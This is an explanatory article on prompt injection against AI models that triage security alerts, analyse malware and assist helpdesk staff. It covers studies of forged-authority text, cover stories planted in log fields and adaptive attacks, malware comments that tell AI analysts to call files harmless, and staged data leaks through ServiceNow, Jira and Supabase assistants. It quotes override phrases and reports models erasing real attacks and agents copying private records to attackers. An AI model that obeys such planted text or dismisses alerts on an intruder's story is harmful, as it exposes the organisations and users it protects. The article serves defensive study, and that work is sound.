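The simplest defence was to put each untrusted field between tags, with a statement in the prompt that the contents were data, not instructions. This lowered the success rate of forged-authority attacks on labels from 68% to 15%. It protected summaries much less, and attacks on them that imitated formatting still succeeded 75% of the time.

Two further defences each combined marking with another measure. The first added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model read them. Forged authority then succeeded on 22% of labels, which is not clearly different from the 15% under marking alone, given only 120 attacks per condition. The second restricted the model's answer to one of three labels or one of three prepared recommendations. Forged authority then succeeded on 33% of labels, or about 40 attacks compared with 18 under marking alone, an increase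 that is unlikely to be due to chance.

A fixed list of answers keeps the intruder's words out of the output, so the model can't return a fake message or a link. But the list has to include "benign", because most alerts in a real queue may deserve it, and that is the answer the intruder wants. The software applies the list after the model has read the forged note, so the note has already influenced the choice. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restriction makes this worse because a model with few options defers to the supposed administrator more often, but they did not test this explanation separately. A helpdesk that limits its model to five priorities has the same problem, since a dishonest ticket can still get the top one.

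For summaries, the restriction cut the success rate of imitated formatting from 75% to 38%, and of forged authority from 44% to 24%. The next table shows the average success rate over all tasks and kinds of text, followed by the success rate of whichever text worked best on each task.

| Defence | Average | Labels, best attack | Summaries, best attack | Recommendations, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
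| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marking | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking and filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking and restricted output | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages make the undefended model look safer than it was. Half of the conditions use plain or disguised commands, which almost never worked, and an intruder who knows this would use something else. If the intruder picks the best text for each task, the mean success rate is 68% without a defence, 43% with marking, 26% with the filter and 30% with restricted output. The filter then does slightly better than restricted output, but the two are too close to rank with confidence. Pandey and Bhujang did not combine these two defences, which an operator could easily do.

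Oddly, adding the filter to marking raised the share of summaries corrupted by plain commands from 5% to 15%. Perhaps the filter removed the words that made the command recognizable but left enough to mislead the model. An attempt to command the model is also good evidence that an entry is malicious, and deleting the attempt hides that evidence from both the model and the human reviewer.

### Would a newer model do better?

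Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is no longer new. Their logs were artificial. Real logging software cuts off long fields and changes some characters, which could break an injected text or occasionally make it more effective. They also chose the injected text in advance, so their figures don't cover an adaptive attacker, who revises the text after each result.

Such figures date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that gave wrong answers at rates based on earlier research. It predicted that, with no defence, plain commands would get 92% of attacks labelled harmless, but the real figure was 0%. Across the conditions, its predictions were off by an average of 22 to 30 percentage points, depending on the task. An operator should therefore test the model it uses, and repeat the test when the model or the prompt changes.

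Newer models also ignore plain commands, but a plausible false story can still mislead them, at least when they examine malware. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified, without changing how the programs ran. Commands to call the file harmless never worked, but Gemini labelled 30 of the 35 benign when the text falsely described the file as part of a security product. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never labelled a file benign, but they gave verdicts milder than "malicious" for 25 and 15 files respectively. Some of those verdicts might have been milder even without the added text, because the files were chosen based on Gemini's original answers, not those of the other two models. A milder verdict can still help an intruder if the security team handles the most severe alerts first.

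Marking the text as untrusted had a limited effect here too. Without a warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 29 of the 35 programs benign. It still labelled 15 benign in a parallel run where the prompt included a warning that the attacker controlled the text in the file and that any claims in it needed verification.

In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had two models help analyse 20 small programs containing planted text that suggested an unsafe action. The models proposed the action in 35 of 40 cases, and still did so in 15 when the software presented the planted text only as data. A model can apparently identify a sentence as part of the file and still follow it. A separate program, which decided which actions to allow, blocked all 15 of these proposals and allowed all 40 legitimate requests from analysts.

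Analysts often examine a program with several tools, and Santos-Grueiro found that an attacker's planted sentence can also seem better supported when more than one tool displays it. In drafts that combined three tools, a rule that counted each display as separate evidence accepted all 32 false claims. When the rule grouped evidence that came from the same place in the program, it accepted none of the false claims and kept all 32 true ones. Logs probably have the same problem. If a firewall and a web server both record the intruder's user agent, a model could treat the two copies as independent confirmation.

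### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Criminals and state-backed groups already write messages for the models that examine their software. Malware analysts commonly have a program extract the readable text from a suspicious file and ask a model what the file does. Computers ignore comments in code when they run it, so a malware author can address the model in a comment without changing how the malware works.

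In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traced this practice through 84 files from four malware families, collected by the security group Cisco Talos between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family is FRUITSHELL, a script that lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely. In the opening comment, its writer tells AI systems that they need not analyse the file and falsely claims that the script only generates prime numbers. Over the following 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four different attackers.

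Copying a comment takes no effort, so its spread doesn't prove that it works. Fetterman reports that the best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That rate would be poor for most attack tools, but the comment is easy to add and the malware runs just as well if the model ignores it. The main risk to the attacker is that the comment draws attention to the file.

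Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a cruder example. In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a half-finished program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many security scanners. The program, which its author had named Skynet, contained a plain command to forget all earlier instructions and report that there was no malware. Check Point Research tried the file on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the command, as GPT-4o-mini did when labelling logs.

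Some later messages are meant to stop the analysis rather than obtain a harmless verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals passwords and browser data from Macs, and attributes it with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea. The file contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks, lack of memory and repeated failures, inside formatting that resembles the prompt of an automated analysis tool. A model that treated the messages as real might stop the analysis because its session appeared to have failed. SentinelLABS inferred this purpose from the file's contents and did not report testing it on a model. The ordinary scanners on VirusTotal had not flagged the file when SentinelLABS wrote its report, although Apple's built-in malware protection recognised it.

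In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* reported a different trick in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. AI developers train their models to refuse such requests, and the attackers apparently hoped that a model reading the script would refuse to continue before it reached the code that downloads further malware.

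Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on what the surrounding software does next. If the software treats a file as safe when the model gives no answer, the attacker succeeds even though the model never called the file safe. If a fixed rule sends every refusal or failed analysis to a person, the attacker at most causes a delay, and the file may get more attention than it would have otherwise.

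Attackers have also targeted the automatic scanners that check public code libraries. In the Hades campaign of June 2026, they infected packages on PyPI, a library for the programming language Python, including some legitimate tools for biologists. The security company Socket found that the attackers had placed fake system instructions and content meant to trigger a refusal ahead of the malicious code. Another company, StepSecurity, found a command to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. ESET, which recounts both findings, also describes a package on npm, the equivalent library for JavaScript, that repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, probably to use up the amount of text the model can read at once before it reaches the malicious code.

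Socket's researchers considered the Hades messages a practical trick against systems that consult a language model first, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*. Conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the code does when it runs, still worked because they don't depend on what a comment means.

The messages also have to be readable for a model to follow them, so Fetterman concludes that defenders can always detect them. Cisco Talos searches for them as a sign of malware. This works well for comments that address an AI system, but it would be less useful against the cover story that Choi and colleagues wrote, which contains no commands and never mentions a model. An earlier version explained individual suspicious functions by name, but some models identified the explanations as excuses, so the team rewrote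 the text in the style of release notes.

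## False explanations that persuade a triage model

The release notes misled Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false account of the program's purpose and contained no commands. An intruder on a company network can mislead a triage model in the same way, because some of the text in a security alert comes from the intruder. Canale measured how often this works on two newer Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the more capable Gemini 4, and then tested a fixed rule that limits which alerts a model may close.

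### From log events to erased attacks

Canale simulated a company with 200 employees, 343 laptops and workstations, and 23 services running on 166 machines, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The company produces about 415,000 log events a day. The events include 26 types of attack, such as an account that logs in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later. They also include harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real incident.

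Ordinary software reads the events first. Its detectors give each suspicious event a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and another program combines the evidence about each person, device or service into a risk *r*:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Suppose a laptop starts with a risk of 0 and triggers two different detectors, each with a weight of 0.5. The first raises the risk to 0.5. The second raises it to 0.75, which triggers an alert because the program's threshold is 0.7. Two more signals of the same weight would bring the risk to 0.94. If nothing else happens, the risk halves every six hours.

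The triage model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and facts from the company's records, such as the person's role, usual working hours and on-call status. The prompt includes warnings that harmless activity often looks suspicious and that the fields contain untrusted data, not instructions. The model must choose between "malicious", "benign" and "needs review", state its confidence and list the events it relied on.

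One attack can raise several alerts, such as one about a stolen account and another about the server the attacker reached with it. If the model closes the first and leaves the second open, an analyst can still find the attack. Canale therefore counts closed alerts separately from erased attacks, which are attacks that the detectors found but that have no open alerts after the model finishes.

### Mistakes the models made unaided

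The detectors found 39 of the 73 attacks in a two-day simulation. Canale then had each model triage the alerts. In one run, Canale added a fixed rule that let the model close an alert only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9 and the computed risk was below 0.9.

| | False alarms per day | Detected attacks still visible | Detected attacks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 39 | 0 |
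| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 22 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 | 12 (31%) |
| Flash-lite with the fixed rule | 7.3 | 28 | 11 (28%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, which an analyst would notice and welcome. The erased attacks would be much harder to notice because nothing about them remains in the queue. Nearly all of these errors were probably the models' own mistakes rather than the result of instruction-like text in the simulated logs. Such text appeared in 10% of the fields that an attacker can write in, but it rarely changed a verdict in another of Canale's tests, described below.

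Neither model invented evidence. On real attacks, 56% of the events that flash-lite cited and 68% of those that Gemini 4 cited belonged to the attack, so the models were often citing the right lines. Flash-lite left 30% of all 73 attacks visible when it had the company's records, and only 21% without them. Letting it search the logs itself raised the share to 47%, but false alarms rose to 18.7 a day.

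Canale also simulated what would happen if the model's verdicts triggered a response. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes. Software that isolated a person or machine after a confident "malicious" verdict cut the median delay to 8.9 minutes, but it contained only 17 attacks, and 2 of its 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found similar errors with different data. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, they replayed recorded logs and had a model investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. They tried five common ways of organising the investigation, which missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts even though nobody was trying to deceive the model. When the model's searches for related activity found nothing, four of the five methods dismissed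 at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing.

Asking the model to check its own work made matters worse. One method of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones. Tsegai and colleagues got better results by having a second model challenge each proposed decision and a third judge the dispute, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, but analysts had to review 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the other methods. These figures count alerts, so they aren't directly comparable with Canale's erased attacks, but they also suggest that models dismiss alerts too easily, a tendency that an intruder's plausible excuse reinforces.

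### Commands and cover stories

Canale first tried fixed texts, such as a command to classify the alert as benign, a command to ignore earlier instructions, and a fake tool call. Canale ran the same simulation with and without them to compare the verdicts. With such text in every field the attacker could write in, flash-lite closed one attack because of it, but kept open three that it had otherwise closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of the text, and tended to call the attacks malicious instead. About 10% of verdicts flipped for no clear reason, so flash-lite's single closure may have been due to chance.

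Canale then used another instance of flash-lite as an adaptive attacker. It wrote text for the fields that an intruder controls, such as a program's file name or the reason given for emergency access. After each attempt, it received the triage model's verdict, but not its reasoning, and tried again. Canale ran all 46 attacks that had a suitable field against flash-lite, with up to eight attempts each. The budget for Gemini 4 ran out after 28 attacks, with up to four attempts each.

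| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed with no added text | 19 | 4 |
| Remaining attacks, which got a cover story | 27 | 24 |
| Closed at the first attempt | 6 (22%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within four attempts | 10 (37%) | 4 (17%) |
| Closed within eight attempts | 15 (56%) | not tried |
| Closed despite the fixed rule, after all attempts | 8 (30%) | 2 (8%) |

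Gemini 4, the stronger model, was harder to fool. If we include the attacks that the models closed unaided, flash-lite had closed 29 of 46 after four attempts (63%) and Gemini 4 had closed 8 of 28 (29%).

The texts that worked gave false explanations for the activity rather than orders. An intruder's program for reading another program's memory had a file name that described an approved debugging session. A command that opened a shell on a server looked like a routine health check, and a request for emergency access mentioned planned maintenance. In some of these texts, the intruder claims that a team has approved the activity. This is close to forged authority, the method that Pandey and Bhujang found most effective at changing an older model's labels, but the intruder doesn't pretend that the team wrote the text. The intruder explains the activity in a place where an honest engineer would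 also explain it.

Lying is risky for the intruder. In 85% of the attempts against flash-lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4, the model classified the case as malicious. Canale's attacker could try again after a failure, but on a real network a failed attempt may prompt an analyst to investigate, so a sensible intruder would rehearse somewhere else first.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) showed how well rehearsal can work. The study tested AI systems that review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project's code. The researchers proposed changes that would bring back 33 security holes that real projects had already patched. When the changes had plain descriptions, the AI reviewers rejected 29 of the 33. Fixed phrases that claimed expertise or correctness gave the attacker no lasting advantage in 264 tests, and sometimes made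 the reviewer more suspicious.

The team then had a language model write a detailed justification for each change, submit it to a private copy of the review system, and revise it after each rejection. The first version passed in 15 of the 33 cases. After up to ten revisions, 32 had passed, including the four that needed no persuasion. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average. The real project would receive only the final version and have no record of the earlier rejections. A company's security prompt is less likely to be public than an open-source project's review settings, but an intruder can use the same commercial model and guess at the prompt.

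A false explanation written for one model may also work on another. Canale tested the attacker's existing texts on a small model trained specifically for this kind of triage. The model closed 5 of 34 attacks with no added text, and 11 when the attacker could pick the best of those texts.

Gemini 4's 17% is also not an upper limit, since it comes from a small attacking model with only four attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) gives an idea of what more effort can achieve, though not in alert triage. The most robust model in that paper, another version of Gemini 4 called Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% at the largest budget.

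### Why a lie passes as data

Canale's prompt told the model to treat every field as data, but a model can follow that instruction and still accept a false explanation. A model can learn to ignore a command to close the alert when it appears in a file name, because commands don't belong there. But a reason for emergency access is supposed to explain why somebody needs it, and the model has to use that explanation to judge the alert. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also points out that false data can mislead agents even if they never follow an outsider's instruction.

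Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, turned this into a short proof. Imagine two alerts about emergency access that are identical in everything the model can see, including the stated reason, which is maintenance. In one, an engineer is telling the truth. In the other, an intruder has stolen the engineer's account. The model must close both with the same probability *q*, because nothing it reads distinguishes them. It then misses a share *q* of such attacks and sends a share 1 − *q* of the honest cases to an analyst for no reason:

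share of attacks missed + share of honest cases sent for review = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

A model that closes 90% of these alerts spares the analysts 90% of the harmless ones but also misses 90% of the attacks. A more intelligent model would face the same trade-off, because the missing information isn't in the prompt. Another source might have it, and if the software can check the maintenance schedule or phone the engineer, the two alerts are no longer identical. The proof doesn't show how often such pairs occur, which depends on how much the company can check. Canale gave the model records of people, services and devices, but no list of approved maintenance work.

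A filter in front of the model has the same difficulty. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. Only one email in each pair claimed that somebody had already authorised an action. Two of Meta's prompt injection filters could hardly tell them apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

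Training against injected commands also did not help in the same experiment. The user had asked only for a summary, so the models should not have replied to any emails. An ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authorisation, compared with 88.2% for a version trained to resist prompt injection. Most of this reflected a general tendency to reply unasked, because the two models also replied to 49.8% and 85.1% of the emails without the claim.

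Tests with fixed attacks can make such defences look much better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested two prompt-based defences, one that uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attacker succeeded against both defences more than 95% of the time.

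The research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that Thornton tested 100 samples and found no significant effect of misleading code comments on the most advanced models. It also describes an experiment in which separating code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

Alexopoulos and colleagues got a similar result by deleting the persuasive text. When they deleted the description, the AI reviewers rejected 16 of the 32 changes that had passed. Deleting the commit message and code comments led the reviewers to reject 12 more. The other four were the ones that had passed with a plain description. Deleting the text works because the security hole is in the code, which the reviewer can still read. In an alert, a program's name and command line may be the main evidence of what the intruder did, so deleting them could hide the attack. Deleting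 everything the sender wrote would leave most support tickets empty.

### Deciding by rule what the model may close

Because a model cannot always detect a lie, Canale limited the damage a successful lie could do. In the final design, any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes straight to an analyst, as do rare and severe signals such as an attempt to break out of a container (a sealed-off environment for running a program). Gemini 4 receives only the remaining alerts, and can close one only by classifying it as benign with at least 0.9 confidence.

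An intruder can influence the confidence number in this rule more than the risk number. The risk comes from the detectors, and a reassuring sentence in a log does not lower it. The confidence comes from the model the intruder is trying to persuade, so a convincing enough story may raise it above the threshold. This may be why the rule only reduced the adaptive attacker's successes in the earlier test from 15 to 8 on flash-lite and from 4 to 2 on Gemini 4.

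For some models, the confidence requirement has no effect. Canale trained several versions of a small open model on labelled alerts, and all of them reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because every training example had contained that number. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and all six runs also made the model close more attacks of types it had not seen in training. It closed 36% of those alerts before training and between 43% and 86% afterwards.

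The reward may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If the probability of an attack is *p*, closing the alert earns (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* on average, while sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4, so a model that estimated a one-in-three chance of an attack would do best to close the alert. Canale treats this as a hypothesis, because a larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

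Canale ran the complete design on three two-day simulations with 209 attacks, and the detectors found 127 of them. Of these, 102 reached an analyst regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 dismissed none of those 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

Gemini 4 had not become much better at recognising attacks. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The detection software in this design links people, devices and services that appear in the same events, and passes 40% of each signal's weight to linked neighbours. An attack on one account therefore tends to raise alerts about the laptop and server linked to it too.

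Canale also measured the rule's effect. Its limits on confidence and risk kept Gemini 4 from erasing 4 of the 127 attacks, but raised false alarms from 3.3 to 5.8 a day. Improving the alerts had a larger effect. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks visible with the earlier detection software and 67% with the linked and better-tuned version, with the same number of false alarms.

Those comparisons understate the rule's value against an intruder who deceives the model, because they measure ordinary mistakes. The rule's main benefit is a guaranteed limit on how many attacks the model can dismiss. Even if an intruder could make the model call everything benign with full confidence, it could dismiss only 25 of the 127 detected attacks. One of Canale's small trained models came fairly close to this worst case, dismissing 15 of the 25, but the other 102 still reached an analyst.

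Gemini 4's perfect score did not hold in three more simulations, which Canale generated after fixing the design. Of the 128 attacks detected in them, 23 depended on Gemini 4, and it erased 4 of those. Over all six simulations, it erased 4 of 48, or 8%. Gemini 4 can also give different answers to the same prompt, so even the original simulations might not produce a zero again.

In the final test, only eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model contained text that an intruder could write. Gemini 4 closed one of those without a cover story when Canale scored it again, which left seven for the adaptive attacker. The attacker had four attempts at each and erased none. Twice, the story persuaded Gemini 4 to close the alert it was aimed at, but another alert about the same attack stayed open because the attacker could not write in it. Seven attacks are too few to show that the design is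 safe. An attacker who succeeded 35% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all seven.

Canale is also the study's only author, and the simulation favours the design in some ways. Every system keeps complete logs, and none of the records that link people to their devices are missing. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source and lacked such links, Canale's detectors found the simulated intruders only once while staying within 100 false alarms a day. The simulated company also faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company with 200 employees would. The share of attacks that a model erases might be similar in a real company, but the analysts' workload would be very different.

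The rule also protects only against attacks that the detectors have found. In the first three simulations, the detectors caught 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune them, but only 17% of attacks of other types. For most attacks of those other types, the intruder would not have needed a cover story, because there was no alert to explain away.

A helpdesk copying this design would need its own risk score, based on something other than the sender's words. It might use account records or the number of similar reports from other people.

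## Support tickets that redirected staff assistants

The most harmful thing the model in Canale's simulation could do was close an alert. Many helpdesks give staff AI assistants that can also open other records, edit them and send messages, usually with the rights of the person using the assistant. If such an assistant follows an instruction in a ticket, the ticket's sender can use some of those rights. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated this on ServiceNow, Atlassian's helpdesk product Jira Service Management, and the database service Supabase. Each time, private data ended up in the attacker's own ticket. The researchers staged all three attacks, but a later attack through the coding tool Cline reached real users.

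### A ticket that brought in a second agent

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested Now Assist, ServiceNow's collection of AI agents. Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One categorises incidents and can read and summarise tickets. The other manages records and can read, create and update tickets and other kinds of task.

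Costello also created a user with few rights. Under ServiceNow's access rules, this user could file tickets but not read anyone else's, including INC0000001, which contained sensitive information. The user filed a new ticket, INC0000002, and in its description field wrote instructions for agents to copy the description of INC0000001 into the new ticket before finishing their work on it. Under these instructions, an agent that could not do the copying could look for others that could.

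The instructions in the new ticket took effect only when the administrator asked the categorising agent to deal with it. The agent read the description and treated the copying request as part of its task. It had no tool for editing records, but Now Assist's agent discovery feature uses a background program to look for another agent that can do what the current one cannot. That program found the record-management agent, which opened INC0000001 and copied its contents into INC0000002. The access rules let users open their own tickets, so the user then read the contents there.

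ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the attack. The text asked the agent to do something else before its task, not to abandon the task, which may be why the protection failed. The administrator could still get the category they had asked for, so they would have had little reason to look further. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, considers the most significant aspect of the attack to be that the victim doesn't see it happen.

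In other tests, Costello used more complicated text to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. On a system that could send email, Costello got an agent to email the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni gives no success rates, so these tests show that the attacks are possible but not how reliably they work.

### Whose permissions applied

Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who starts the interaction, unless the customer configures them differently. Customers usually want this, since an administrator's assistant would be of little use if it could not see what the administrator sees. As a result, no step of the copying broke an access rule. The administrator had the right to read INC0000001 and to edit INC0000002. The access rules depend on whose account a request comes from, and every request came from the administrator's, although the instruction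 to copy came from someone who could not read INC0000001.

A stricter rule would take both people into account. vidarh, a commenter on Hacker News (a discussion forum, not the news site), proposed one in July 2025 in a thread about the Supabase attack. Under this rule, an assistant that reads somebody's text keeps only the rights that it shares with that person. If *R* is the set of actions open to the reader and *W* the set open to the writer, then

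permitted actions = *R* ∩ *W*

where ∩ picks out the actions that belong to both sets. Reading INC0000001 belongs to *R* but not to *W*, so Costello's attack would have failed at that step, however persuasive the text.

The rule becomes awkward when the assistant reads several tickets, because it loses more rights with each new author. If a support agent asks for a summary of the ten newest tickets, from ten customers who can each see only their own, the assistant loses the right to open the second ticket after reading the first. vidarh proposed reading each ticket in a separate session with its own rights and passing only heavily cleaned data between sessions, but expected this to be very hard to get right.

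Many helpdesks do not let senders set the priority of their own tickets, so a triage assistant with only the sender's rights could not set it either. The helpdesk would have to exempt the priority field, the field a dishonest sender most wants to change. Limiting the assistant to the sender's rights would therefore keep other people's records private but do little to protect the order of the queue.

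### The defaults, and ServiceNow's reply

Agent discovery depended on three settings, and the defaults all helped the attacker. First, the underlying language model had to support discovery, and both available models did. Second, the two agents had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically puts agents in one team when a customer deploys them to the same chat channel. Third, the second agent had to be discoverable, and ServiceNow makes every agent discoverable when the customer publishes it. An administrator who published a categorising agent and a record-management agent for unrelated reasons would have connected them without intending to.

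AppOmni writes that such attacks also require the agents' tools to run autonomously, and advises customers to put any tool that edits records or sends email in supervised mode, where a person confirms each action. Autonomous mode may not have been the default. In later research on the same record-management agent, Costello found that its tool for creating records was already in supervised mode. If its other tools came with the same setting, a customer would have had to change it before the ticket attack could work. A system-wide ServiceNow option, off by default, makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if any of them is.

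ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and changed its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello also told The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", and found this alarming because customers easily overlook the settings. Discovery worked as ServiceNow had designed it, since one agent found another that could finish a job. But part of that job came from a stranger, and the design did not distinguish it from the part that came from the administrator. Even with better documentation, customers still have to notice this and change the settings themselves.

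AppOmni has a commercial interest here because it sells software that monitors ServiceNow agents, which it recommends in the same article. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, however, so this interest matters less. AppOmni's other main recommendation is to split agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task. An injected prompt could still redirect the categorising agent, but its team would include no powerful agent for it to call.

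Reports on this attack often mention a different flaw in the same product, CVE-2025-12420, which Costello also discovered. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* covers both and rates the severity of CVE-2025-12420 at 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni explains that ServiceNow had shipped the same secret key to every customer and identified users by email address alone. Someone without an account could therefore pose as an administrator and give orders to the AI agents directly, without a ticket or misleading text. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow fixed it on most of the systems it hosts. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

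The record-management agent's supervised tool required confirmation in that attack, but the attacker was posing as the administrator and could provide it. In the ticket attack, the confirmation request would go to the real administrator. ServiceNow has since removed the record-management agent, so the ticket attack can no longer use that prebuilt agent, but customers can still build agents that are just as powerful.

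### An outsider's ticket in Jira

Costello's attacker had an account with the company. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), from the security company Cato Networks, showed that an outsider could do something similar. The target was Jira Service Management, where customers file requests through a web portal. In May 2025, Atlassian had released a server that connects its products to outside language models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to give models access to data and software tools. A support engineer can use the server to have a model summarise a ticket, classify it or draft a reply.

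The attacker in the demonstration files a ticket that contains instructions, and a support engineer asks Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model to process it. The model has the engineer's access, so when it follows the instructions, it can collect internal data that the attacker isn't allowed to see. It then writes the data into the ticket, where the attacker reads it. The attacker never connects to Atlassian's MCP server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*, the attacker can be an anonymous user of the portal.

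Waizel and colleagues also used an ordinary web search to find many service portals that attackers could target. A portal is vulnerable to this attack only if the staff behind it use an assistant with access to internal data, so the number of portals is a poor measure of how many companies are at risk.

They then describe a more alarming attack, which they did not demonstrate. A criminal takes over the email account of a company's business partner and files a request for a new feature. When a product manager answers it with an automatic reply, the assistant follows hidden instructions and adds a comment to every open issue in Jira, with a link to a page that looks like an internal document. The next day, an engineer clicks the link and the page installs malware. The criminal then steals the engineer's passwords and moves through the company's network.

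The demonstration supports only the middle part of this scenario, in which an assistant writes what a stranger wants it to write. The criminal would also need conventional hacking to obtain the partner's account and a web page that can infect a visitor's computer. The assistant would add a believable link in hundreds of places, presumably under the product manager's name.

Atlassian addressed such attacks in an undated note to customers, which doesn't mention Cato Networks. The company calls using programs that connect a model through MCP "a customer-elected action" and concedes that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". It recommends giving the AI as little access as possible, requiring a person's approval before any action that changes data, and logging everything the AI does. Atlassian describes the risk accurately but, like ServiceNow, leaves customers to manage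 it.

In his June 2025 post *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol*, Willison wrote that it was unclear whether Atlassian had fixed anything, and hard to know what it could fix. He advised having a person confirm any reply that an attacker might see before the assistant posts it. This would have interrupted the demonstrated attack, provided that the engineer read the reply before approving it. Waizel and colleagues suggest a broader rule that blocks, or at least reports, any request from an assistant to create, add or edit something. Their employer sells software that enforces such rules. A helpdesk that blocked these requests would lose some of the assistant's usefulness, because the assistant could no longer set a ticket's category or priority.

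Data can also leave by routes other than the ticket. PromptArmor later found that injected text could make Rovo, Atlassian's own assistant, open an address on the attacker's website with data attached from Jira and Confluence (Atlassian's system for shared documents). Switching off web search did not prevent this, because the setting did not remove the tool for opening search results. Users who returned to the chat saw suggested updates to their tickets and no trace of the attack.

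### A support message that reached the database

The third demonstration involved a software developer instead of a support engineer. Many small companies keep their application's data, including support tickets, in a Supabase database. A feature called row-level security limits each user to certain rows, so a customer who opens the support page sees only their own messages. Developers can connect an AI assistant to the database through Supabase's MCP server.

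Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* quotes a July 2025 account by General Analysis, an AI security company. An attacker files a support ticket with instructions for the assistant in Cursor, a code editor, to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. When a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, the assistant reads the instructions, looks up the tokens, and inserts them into the table that holds the support conversation. The attacker then opens the ticket and finds the tokens there.

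The developer's request required reading only a table of tickets and perhaps one of messages, but the assistant was using a database role that row-level security does not restrict, so it could read and write everything. The damage could also spread beyond this database, since software commonly uses such tokens to log in to other services.

General Analysis ran the attack on a database it had set up for the purpose. In September 2025, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* said there had been no reported case of a customer losing data this way. Supabase also disputed the claim that its MCP server bypasses row-level security, saying the security remains fully enforced, but acknowledged that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. In both accounts, the database enforced row-level security on everyone subject to it, but the assistant was not, so a customer's data could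 still leak.

Supabase had responded before the dispute became widely known. In July, an engineer who posts on Hacker News as gregnr wrote that the company had begun a few weeks earlier to recommend read-only access and to surround query results with warnings against following any instructions in them. It also tested the warnings on weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The published attacks stopped working, but gregnr said prompt injection remained unsolved. gregnr also complained that General Analysis had ignored Supabase's procedure for reporting flaws and had not answered the company's messages.

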